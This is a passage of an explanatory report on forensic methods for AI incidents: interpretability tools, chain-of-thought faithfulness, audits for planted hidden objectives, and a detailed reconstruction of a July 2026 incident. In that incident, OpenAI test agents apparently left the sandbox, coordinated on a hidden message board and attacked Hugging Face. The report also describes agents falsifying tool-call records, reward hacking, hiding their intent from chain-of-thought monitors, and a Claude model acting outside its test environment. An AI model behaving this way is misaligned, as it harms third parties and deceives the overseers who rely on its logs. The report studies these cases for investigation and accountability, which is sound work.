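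However, such methods can depend heavily on their settings. Schneider and Breitinger also tried to detect whether the investigators' images left out something the network had learned to recognise. When they halved the threshold for calling a feature inactive, the success rate fell from 92% to 13% for one combination of network and data, but rose from 33% to 87% for another. Investigators who do not already know whether the images left something out cannot tell which threshold to use.

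All these networks only classified images. If investigators found activations in the warehouse robot that respond to people, they would know that it detects people but not how it acts when it does. Tapley and colleagues' toolkit comes closer to showing how a policy behaves over time. It groups situations by internal data, such as the probability of the most likely action, and maps how the policy moves from one group to another. Investigators can use this map to see how the policy usually gets into trouble, but they still have to interpret the numbers. In the spacecraft example, one group combined low reward with high confidence. The images showed the craft correcting its position to land between the flags, although the numbers alone might suggest a confident mistake.

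### What saliency maps leave open

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. If the map for the warehouse robot lit up around the worker, it would not show whether the robot had responded to a person or to the vest.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used saliency maps to explain reinforcement-learning agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers, and only three came with further experiments. They then examined a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Skilled agents often open a tunnel through the bricks, and saliency maps highlight it, so people have concluded that the agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel by mirroring the bricks, sometimes mirroring the ball and paddle as well. The highlighting did not follow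 the tunnel, which suggests that the agent had not learned a general rule about tunnels.

Atrey and colleagues also criticise how researchers produce saliency maps. Many methods blur or grey out part of the image, which creates pictures the game could never show, so the network's response to them may reveal little about how the agent plays. Atrey and colleagues instead change the state of the game and let it draw the new picture. They recommend that researchers state what the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned and what behaviour follows, so that a test can prove the claim wrong.

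In the CoinRun study, Langosco and colleagues made a similar map of the agent's value estimates. It highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, but from the map alone they could not rule out that the coin mattered too. They learned more by comparing the estimates with and without a coin on the screen.

### Editing activations

An activation that rises whenever a person appears may cause the robot's behaviour, or it may be a by-product that the rest of the network does not use. Investigators with white-box access can find out which by changing the activation while the policy runs and checking whether the action changes.

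In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. Three measures of distance predicted its choice in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was near. It had apparently learned two goals, and which one it followed depended partly on the situation.

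About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids, called channels, which correspond roughly to maps of the maze. Mini and colleagues noticed that 11 of these channels had high activations where the cheese was. This was only a correlation, so they tested whether the channels affected the agent's choices by replacing their activations with ones from another maze. The agent's preferred action at the point where it had to choose changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choice mostly through the location of the cheese, though the 11% suggests that they also carry other information.

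Changing one of the network's 32,768 activations at that point was often enough to send the agent to a different part of the maze. But moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track it. If a behaviour remains after investigators switch off one component, that component may still have contributed to it, because another may have taken over. Counterfactual replay has the same difficulty when either of two errors would have caused the harm on its own.

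The direction of a change to the activations can matter too. Mini and colleagues calculated the difference that the cheese made to the activations. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. With the corresponding difference for the top right corner, adding had an effect and subtracting did not. An investigator who tried only one direction could have missed one of these effects.

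In the warehouse, investigators could compare the older checkpoint, which keeps its speed near people, with the newer one, which slows down. They would give both the same observation of a worker, find the activations that differ most and copy them from the newer checkpoint into the older one. If the robot then slows down, the copied activations account for at least part of the difference in behaviour. This works best when the checkpoints are close together in training, since the same channel may have different functions in checkpoints that are further apart.

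Researchers have used similar comparisons to find out what a language model learned in its latest training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models' activations before and after training on a narrow subject. The subject showed up in the difference even when the models were reading the first few words of unrelated text. Adding the difference to a model's activations made the model write text similar to the training data. This could give investigators a lead when the training data is missing. But the trace largely disappeared when the narrow data had been mixed with ordinary text, which is closer to how companies train their main models.

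### Chain of thought as testimony

For language agents, investigators may also have a chain of thought that appears to give the reason for an action. They should treat it as evidence that can be very informative but may leave out the real reason.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's chain of thought leaves out something that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

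The researchers also trained a model in six environments with flaws it could exploit for reward. The model learned to exploit them on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. These models are old, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

At such rates, a missing reason is much weaker evidence than a stated one. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that a planted instruction influenced an agent, and that the instruction would appear in an influenced agent's chain of thought 25% of the time. If it does not appear, the probability of influence falls only to 0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5), or 43%. If it does appear, and would appear in an uninfluenced agent's chain of thought only 1% of the time, the probability rises to 96%.

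What a chain of thought includes can also mislead investigators. For example, Claude Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated misled one of Anthropic's monitors. Investigators should therefore assess the agent's actions before reading its reasoning.

The chain of thought is still useful evidence. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used one language model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought and 60% when it saw only the actions. They then penalised the cheating model for expressing its intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated, but the intention no longer appeared in its chain of thought. Investigators therefore need to find out whether developers ever trained the agent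 on its chain of thought, as Anthropic accidentally did in some of its runs.

A model can follow a hint to a quiz answer without working anything out, so it has no need to write about the hint. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models have to write down some of their reasoning for sufficiently hard tasks, because they cannot do all of it internally. A model's written reasoning is therefore more likely to contain the important steps of a long attack than the hint that led it to choose B in a quiz.

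Investigators can test a stated reason by editing it. Suppose the agent that deleted the customer records had written, "This is only the test server." They could remove that sentence, let the agent continue from the same point 20 times and compare the results with 20 unchanged runs. If deletions fall from 18 to 6, the sentence contributed to the deletion. If the number hardly changes, the agent may have had another reason or drawn the same conclusion again from the rest of the text.

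### Blind tests with planted objectives

In most real cases, nobody knows for certain what a policy has learned, so it is hard to judge how reliable these methods are. Researchers can test the methods by training a model to have a particular objective and asking others to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do whatever it predicted reward models, the learned graders used in training, would score highly, even where their scoring was faulty. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then looked for anything worrying about the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

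The three successful teams searched the training data, used prompts designed to get the model to reveal its behaviour, and examined its activations with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can try to label. The team that failed had the least access, which suggests that access matters, but four teams are too few to be sure. If access had made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be that team. The experiment also cannot separate the benefit of having the weights from that of having the training data.

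*AuditBench* (2026) expanded the test to 56 language models and 14 kinds of planted behaviour. An AI agent acted as the investigator, so the researchers could compare its results with different tools. It did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to produce varied prompts. Tools for examining the network sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well by themselves did not make the agent more successful. This is consistent with the earlier result, because human experts may make better use of internal access than an AI agent, and the three successful teams also had the training data.

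Models that had learned the researchers' planted behaviour from documents describing it were much easier to investigate than models that had learned it from example conversations. A success rate on models trained one way may therefore not carry over to models trained another way, let alone to behaviour that nobody planted.

Planted objectives may be easier to find than natural ones for other reasons too. Researchers usually plant a single objective that they can describe in a sentence, but the maze agent had two goals and switched between them. Planting often involves narrow training, which leaves the kind of trace that Minder and colleagues found. The investigators also know, or can guess, that there is something to find.

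This last advantage can make a method look far more reliable than it would be in practice. Suppose a method detects 75% of planted objectives and raises a false alarm for 10% of normal models. If half the models in the test have a planted objective, 88% of the alarms are correct, but if only one in 50 real policies has a comparable hidden objective, the share of correct alarms falls to about 13%. Investigators should insist on tests that include plenty of normal models.

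If investigators cannot find a simple, deliberately planted objective with a method, they have little reason to trust that method after an accident. They could also practise on agents like the one in CoinRun, which learned the wrong goal through ordinary training with a correct reward. A team that had not seen the training levels could guess what the agent is pursuing, then move the coin to check.

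## The investigations of the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

The investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face could not check their conclusions against a known answer, as teams searching for a planted objective can do by asking the researchers who planted it. The agents had also left far more text than the investigators could read.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 of them began leaving messages for one another on an internal service that OpenAI provided for installing software, and some found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, where they gained control of some servers and copied private data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity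 on its own systems on 19 July. A day later, it found Hugging Face credentials in its agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, which linked the suspicious activity to the attack.

Two reports on the attack appeared on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one from its own records. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, is by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at the AI safety group Redwood Research. Their report describes what the agents did and wrote, mostly between 7 and 13 July. They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so that part of the explanation comes from OpenAI alone.

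Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the attacking agents to an unreleased OpenAI research model and about 5% to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither report says whether all the research model's agents ran the same checkpoint. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model. The outside investigators could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. The investigators therefore had to work from records instead of using counterfactual replay with the policy that had acted.

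### From selected transcripts to a nearly complete set

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen this way can show how an attack unfolded, but it overstates the share of agents that took part. For example, if 700 of 1,200 agents attacked (58%) and the search returned 280 attackers and 5 other agents, attackers would make up 98% of the set.

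The investigators could test how much was missing from the selected transcripts because they had a copy of the message board. It held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, which they reassembled into over 70,000 messages and files. They drew 100 messages at random, picked out the 15 that concerned Hugging Face, and looked for the agent that had written each one. They could identify the agent for only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and identified it for six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced about a quarter to the agents that wrote them. The selected transcripts therefore covered less than half of the attack.

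For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It searched the ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July for every transcript that mentioned the board's location, whether or not the agent had attacked anyone. This produced 1,196 transcripts and brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 messages. This time, their AI analyst traced 93 of them to the exact actions that produced them and identified the probable author of six more, but could not find an author for the last one.

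Wijk and colleagues conclude from this that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Both figures are estimates from a small sample. With one miss in 100, about 5% of messages could still have an unknown author, and with 93 successes, the transcripts could record anywhere from about 86% to 97% of the activity.

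Much of the missing activity was lost when the agents' virtual computers reset. A reset erased the latest part of the transcript and returned the agent to an earlier state, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent wrote in its chain of thought about seeing messages it did not remember sending.

The test also cannot reveal agents that communicated somewhere else, because it starts from messages on one board. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same service, and the investigators found only a small amount of communication elsewhere. Some of the board's messages may have been edited or deleted before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because agents had gained enough control of the service to do this by 19 July. The investigators saw several attempts in the transcripts and no successes, but they had no transcripts from 19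 July.

With the larger set, the investigators discovered on their third visit that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They could also trace almost any message to its author and confirm that each name on the board usually belonged to one agent. They had previously mistaken part of one agent's name for a phase of a project.

But even the larger set includes only agents that had found the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them. To learn why these agents joined, investigators also need to compare their transcripts with those of agents that had the same model and tasks but weren't on the board.

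### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts included an approximate start and end time for each run, but no times for the actions in between. Without these, the investigators could not tell which agent had discovered something and which had copied it. They estimated the missing times by finding the steps where a tool had returned the current time and spacing the steps between them evenly.

Suppose a transcript has timestamps of 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160. Step 120 is a third of the way between them, so its estimated time is 10:10. But if step 101 was a command that took 20 minutes, the other 59 steps took 10 minutes in total, and step 120 happened at about 10:23.

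To measure such errors, the investigators hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 trials, half the estimates were within 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. Known times tend to occur close together, so this test overrepresents busy stretches. Where known times were sparse, or near the start or end of a transcript, estimates could be hours off, and the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions. For ten of these, the investigators had read the time directly from tool responses and were right to within seconds. For the other ten, they had estimated the time and were right to within a few minutes.

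The main events also match the timeline that OpenAI published:

| Event | Wijk and colleagues (UTC) | OpenAI (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| An agent shares working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, about 09:40 | 10 July, 09:41 |
| A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data | 11 July, about 04:40 | 11 July, 04:38 |
| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 |

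This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because each side used some of the other's work. They also disagree on a detail, as Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials in the first find and OpenAI counts 14.

Errors of a few minutes in the estimated times hardly affect the account of the attack, but they can change which agent seems to have influenced which. At least three agents appear to have falsified a tool response before the agent whose method later spread. They may have invented the method independently, or the estimated times may be wrong. One falsified entry seemed to predate the board, which the investigators put down to an error. An agent's reasoning can be better evidence of copying than the order of events. For example, one agent looked at another's new mailbox, wrote in its chain of thought that it would use the same convention, and then created its own mailbox.

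### Falsified entries

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, the agent had falsified tool calls and so altered the evidence of its own actions. A transcript might record a different command from the one the computer had run, or a response that the agent had made up.

The 96 cases are a minimum, because the AI classifier that found them missed others, including falsification by the agent that had started the board. If the classifier detected only half the cases, the true share would be about 15%.

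All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Wijk and colleagues argue that if any agent had erased all trace of its tampering, they would also expect to see attempts of intermediate sophistication, and they saw none. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the same classifiers would have caught them.

The damage is limited because an agent had to prepare the falsification with actions that are visible in its transcript. If these preparations begin at step 400 of 1,000, investigators can rely on the first 399 steps and look for independent support for the rest, for example in messages on the board. The agents also seem not to have manipulated their chain of thought. A search for attempts to do so found none, and agents often wrote there that a falsified response had worked.

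### AI analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 2 million, a person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 144,000 hours to read all 1,300, or more than 70 working years. The investigators had six days and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts, classify behaviour and write summaries totalling well over a thousand pages.

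Errors by the AI analysts are the most serious limit on the investigators' findings. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, reviewing the case, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

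GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Using a second instance of the same model as an analyst adds little protection, since it may share the first one's bias. Investigators could instead give a sample of the same transcripts to another developer's model and to people, and compare the results.

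The results also depend on the definition given to a classifier. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser searches gave about 50%. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human to what was going on returned ten cases, of which only three to six were genuine, and none of those agents had acted on the idea.

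The findings are therefore not equally trustworthy. Anyone with the data can check the number of messages or the time of a post with an ordinary text search. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from an AI classifier, but people can verify whether an agent took part by checking its actions. Claims about what the agents wanted depend much more on an analyst's judgement.

### OpenAI's review of training

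Only OpenAI had the training rollouts. It searched the chains of thought, actions and final outputs from millions of past training and evaluation rollouts for behaviour like that in the attack. Anthropic also used this method, the retrospective grading of stored rollouts.

OpenAI found cases in which training had rewarded unintended methods. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden original and observing the outputs. The agent got direct access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. In another task, the agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but its interface had no way to set one. It gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

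The second task could not be solved as intended, and such tasks can have a strong effect in training. Suppose an agent attempts one of these tasks 1,000 times. Honest attempts always earn 0. If 50 attempts use an unintended method and one succeeds, earning 1, those 50 average 0.02, and the only rewarded attempt is one that got round the rules. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks but cannot catch them all at this scale.

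OpenAI also looked at how agents' behaviour changed during the training runs that produced the models involved. Cheating rose, though most of it involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. In one run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for things they were not supposed to use. In one such run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

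A flat total can hide a rise in serious cases. If 100 of every 10,000 rollouts contain unauthorised communication throughout training, and the serious cases among them rise from 5 to 40, the total rate stays at 1% while serious cases become eight times as common.

The policy might have communicated more seriously in June than in May without having changed. An agent posted the first known message on the internal service on 12 May, during training, and others soon found it and replied. As messages accumulated, agents that found them had more to read and more reason to answer. OpenAI could test this explanation by running the same checkpoint with an early copy of the messages and again with a later one. It took the original service offline on 5 July and says that it preserved the storage, so the early messages may still exist.

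OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training with an official tool for cooperating with other agents, where communication is useful. In some training rollouts, agents left notes on shared systems as a memory aid or to test something. Other agents found the notes and inferred that other agents were present. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI does not compare models trained with and without the tool.

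OpenAI reports no retraining test of any kind, whether without the rewarded examples or without access to the message board.

### Four possible causes

OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, a persistent model and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Reinforcement in training is a fourth cause, and may have made the agents more susceptible to the other three.

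| Suspected cause | Main evidence | Did the investigators vary it deliberately? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement in training | Rewarded examples and rising rates during training | No |
| Impossible tasks | Most tasks discussed on the board were ones no model had ever solved | No |
| Persistence | Agents with more reasoning effort joined the board more often | Partly, since OpenAI set the effort |
| Influence of other agents | Nearly all agents already on the board joined the attack | No |

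The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever answered correctly, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks, or about 270 to 360, are impossible to solve in the intended way. This differs from the number of unsolved tasks, probably because models sometimes got a correct answer by another route and OpenAI's scoring did not check the route.

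Impossible tasks are also hard to separate from persistence. An agent that solves its task stops, while an agent with an impossible task may keep going until its budget runs out. If an agent has a 5% chance of discovering the board in each hour of work, its overall chance is 5% after one hour and 91% after 48 hours (1 − 0.95⁴⁸). Impossible tasks could therefore produce the whole pattern just by keeping agents running. To test for a further effect, investigators would have to compare agents with solvable and impossible tasks after the same number of hours.

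OpenAI's evidence on persistence is closer to an experiment. It gave agents different amounts of reasoning effort, and those allowed to work longer were more likely to probe their surroundings and join the board. This is stronger evidence than a trend because the agents did not choose their own effort levels. But OpenAI does not say whether agents at high and low effort had the same mix of tasks or started at the same time. Start time matters because an agent that started and finished on 8 July may have found nothing, while one that started on 10 July found a busy board.

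A larger budget lets an agent continue for longer, whereas a more persistent policy makes it less likely to give up before the budget runs out. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and that model did most of the attacking. OpenAI's search for the third visit found 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, but these counts are weak evidence of which model was more inclined to join, because the reports don't include how many agents of each model OpenAI launched.

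The evidence that agents influenced one another is how quickly they joined the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand took part. The share rose rapidly from about 20% after one agent posted that it had found a way to extract data. In its chain of thought, one agent justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it." In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.

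Agents could also restrain one another. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset from an account it had no right to use, and asked the board for permission. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea.

Agents that read a message on the board, however, learned both that there was a new opportunity and that others were taking it. Agents running the same policy, with the same problem, might all have responded to the opportunity even if they had thought they were alone. Investigators could separate these effects by replaying runs from just before an agent read the message. Some replays would keep the whole message, some would keep only the technical information, and some would remove the message entirely. Nobody has reported such a test. The 700 attackers are also not 700 independent pieces of evidence, because they all read the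 same board, and many of them might not have joined anything if its founder had never posted.

OpenAI ran one experiment after the attack, which tested the effect of the instructions given to the agents. It built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall to less than a hundredth of its original level when the model ran with the prompt and software from one of OpenAI's products instead of the plain prompts OpenAI uses to test research models. The report identifies the product as ChatGPT in one place and as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another.

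This suggests that the behaviour depended strongly on the agent's instructions and set-up, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives neither the original rate nor the number of runs. If the original rate was 20%, a hundredfold drop would leave 0.2%, or one case in 500 runs, which a small test could not measure. The prompt and the software also changed together, so their effects cannot be separated. OpenAI does not say which model it tested, and if it was not the research model, the result may not apply to the policy behind most of the attack. Finding a prompt that prevents a behaviour also may not reveal the cause, because a clear instruction can restrain an agent whatever made it inclined to misbehave.

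### Solutions or the scorer

The reports give different accounts of the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to know how the scorer, the program that marked their answers, worked. An AI analyst examined 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour and tagged every reason that appeared in their transcripts:

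| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or transcripts from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

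When the analyst chose one main reason for each agent, it was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these tags in detail. The categories also overlap, because a transcript of an earlier attempt could reveal a solution or show how the scorer had marked that attempt.

The sequence of events supports their conclusion better than the tags do. By the morning of 9 July, two days before the attack, agents had worked out how to calculate the expected answer to any task. They did not simply submit it, because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. They still needed a way to make their answers look legitimate. A genuine solution would also have helped, but many agents had already concluded that their task had none.

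The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version checked only the answer. When the return test is applied to the scoring rule actually in use, an agent would have got full marks by submitting the calculated answer, so attacking Hugging Face could not have raised its score. The scoring rule therefore cannot explain the attack without the agents' false belief about it.

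Part of the disagreement is due to scope. OpenAI's account goes back to May, when agents searched Hugging Face for files their tasks needed, while the tags cover a single hour on 11 July. But the two still seem to disagree about the attack itself, and OpenAI publishes no count of motives to support its version. The disagreement matters for prevention because most of these agents would still have had a reason to attack if OpenAI had only kept solutions out of their reach.

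### Whether the tampering reached the logs

Both reports describe agents that tried to mislead the automatic scorer. Both investigations found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers, although Wijk and colleagues found some misleading descriptions on changes submitted to Hugging Face. The outside investigators also saw many attempts to rewrite earlier parts of a transcript, but none worked.

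The two reports disagree about the entries that agents falsified during their runs. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both reports cover the same agents on the same days, so a difference in scope does not explain the disagreement. OpenAI had commented on a draft of the outside report that included this finding.

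Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a separate record that the agents could not reach. Or OpenAI may mean only that the log correctly stored whatever the tool returned, even if the agent had falsified it. A monitor would then read an accurate copy of a false response and be wrong about what the computer had done. OpenAI does not say which it means, but it could settle the question by publishing its monitors' log of a tool call that appears in one of the 96 transcripts, so that the two records can be compared.

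## Standards of proof and access for investigators

OpenAI and the outside investigators could leave their disagreement about the logs unresolved because neither had to prove anything in court. In a US lawsuit, a judge would first have to decide whether to let an expert present such findings.

### The Daubert criteria

US courts used to apply the Frye test, which admitted scientific evidence only if the scientific community generally accepted it. In 1993, the Supreme Court set out broader criteria for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Baggili and Behzadan summarise them as four questions:

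1. Can the method be tested, and has anyone tested it?
2. Does it have a known error rate?
3. Has somebody published it, and have peers reviewed it?
4. Does the relevant scientific community generally accept it?

Judges weigh the answers together, so a new method can pass without general acceptance. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Under its current text, as given in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, the side that calls the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. The 2023 amendment made this explicit because some courts had left doubts about reliability for the jury to weigh.

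A sound method can still fail these requirements in a particular case. If the warehouse robot's log contains only actions, an expert who compares checkpoints has too few facts. If the expert computes the probabilities with the wrong serving software, the method's application is unreliable.

### Error rates for likelihood comparison

Investigators can test likelihood comparison on logs whose source they know. They hide which checkpoint produced each log, apply the method and count the mistakes.

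They can also calculate a limit on one kind of error. If checkpoint 1 produced the log, the probability of a ratio of k or more in favour of checkpoint 2 is at most 1/k. This is because the ratio, averaged over all the logs that checkpoint 1 might produce, is at most 1:

Σ P(log | π₁) × P(log | π₂) / P(log | π₁) = Σ P(log | π₂) ≤ 1

The ratio's average across those logs cannot exceed 1, so the ratio can reach k in at most a fraction 1/k of them. A ratio of 4.5, as in the four-action example, could therefore arise by chance up to 22% of the time. For a ratio of 6,859, from three earlier encounters with people, the limit is about 0.015%.

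This limit does not depend on investigators' starting odds, which makes it easier to defend in court. But it assumes an accurate log and a complete list of candidate behaviours. A missing candidate or a faulty sensor record may cause far more errors than chance does, so tests should include such faults. Tests should also be large, because if the true error rate were 1%, a test on 300 logs would still show no errors about 5% of the time.

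Courts already know likelihood ratios from DNA evidence, which helps with general acceptance. But Schneider and Breitinger's published example covers single decisions by an image classifier, so it gives no error rate for whole trajectories.

### Error rates for counterfactual replay

The ReplayRCA benchmark's published figures are only a partial guide to the error rate of counterfactual replay. They come from a simulated office and from failures that usually happened again, and they measure how well models choose a correction, not how often replay leads investigators to the wrong cause.

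Anthropic used a form of replay on real incidents, including the one in which Claude Mythos 5 claimed to be in a simulation. The investigators went back to the point where the model was about to commit to publishing a malicious software package, added signs that the internet was real and let it continue. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. Its stated belief that the target was simulated therefore does not seem to have been what allowed it to proceed.

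When the investigators told the model unambiguously that it was on the public internet, it never continued by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. When they reminded it which systems were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of runs if the reminder came last, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier.

An opposing expert could question how faithfully these replays reproduced the incident. In the longer ones, another Claude model made up the tool responses. The earlier part of the transcript also contained harmful behaviour, which the model might simply have continued.

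The investigators also used a language model to grade the outcomes. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate, because a grader's errors may affect both conditions alike. If a grader misses 20% of cases in both conditions, true rates of 90% and 40% become measured rates of 72% and 32%, which are still in the same order. But a grader that is more lenient when the transcript mentions a simulation, as one of Anthropic's monitors was, could produce a difference in measured rates when the true rates are the same.

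Replay can also show that a model is less safe than it first appeared. In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real, but it carried on attacking in most of the replays. A developer who cited only the original run as evidence would therefore overstate the model's safety.

### Error rates for internal analysis

Anthropic used two tools for its internal analysis. Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in a paragraph of text, but the descriptions can contain fabricated details. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word, so it gives only a score for each word. Anthropic treats a finding as meaningful evidence when both tools indicate similar concepts.

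Agreement between the two tools is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each gives a false alarm in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm in 1% of cases, but if they always err together, the figure stays at 10%. Both tools read the same activations, so investigators can't assume that their errors are independent.

Published success rates for internal analysis come largely from tests in which researchers planted an objective in a network or tampered with it. The rates varied with how the researchers planted the behaviour and with the method's settings. An expert who cites such a rate would have to explain why the test conditions resemble those of the accident, and show that nobody chose the settings after seeing the result.

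General acceptance of a forensic method is a poor substitute for a known error rate. Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and a model's answers to follow-up questions more than replay or internal analysis, because researchers have the most experience with them. Yet relying on the chain of thought had already misled the company. On 30 July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation. It later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool response in isolation, and they judged 79% of the responses to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

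Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions also depended on who was supposed to read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its ordinary answers and in 27% of those the investigators described as private notes.

Investigators who have only black-box access may build a replica of the model to test. Baggili and Behzadan point out that a replica is approximate, so investigators would need a way to measure its uncertainty before findings from it could be legally sound. Baggili and Behzadan also complain that AI safety researchers and digital forensics experts do not work together, which leaves it unclear whose acceptance should count.

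### Evidence from AI analysts

Investigators of large incidents increasingly depend on AI to read the records, but a lawyer can't cross-examine a classifier about its judgement as they could a human expert. US rule-makers have considered a new Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence. According to the law firm Proskauer, the rule appears on paper simply to apply the Daubert standard to such evidence. Critics such as the American Association for Justice called it too broad. The advisory committee reviewed the proposal on 7 May 2026 (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). In June, its parent committee sent the rule back for revision and further study.

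An expert who relies on an AI classifier must still satisfy Rule 702. For the 700 attackers in the Hugging Face case, the expert might have to check a random sample of the classifier's results by hand, including results for agents it did not flag.

### How certain investigators need to be

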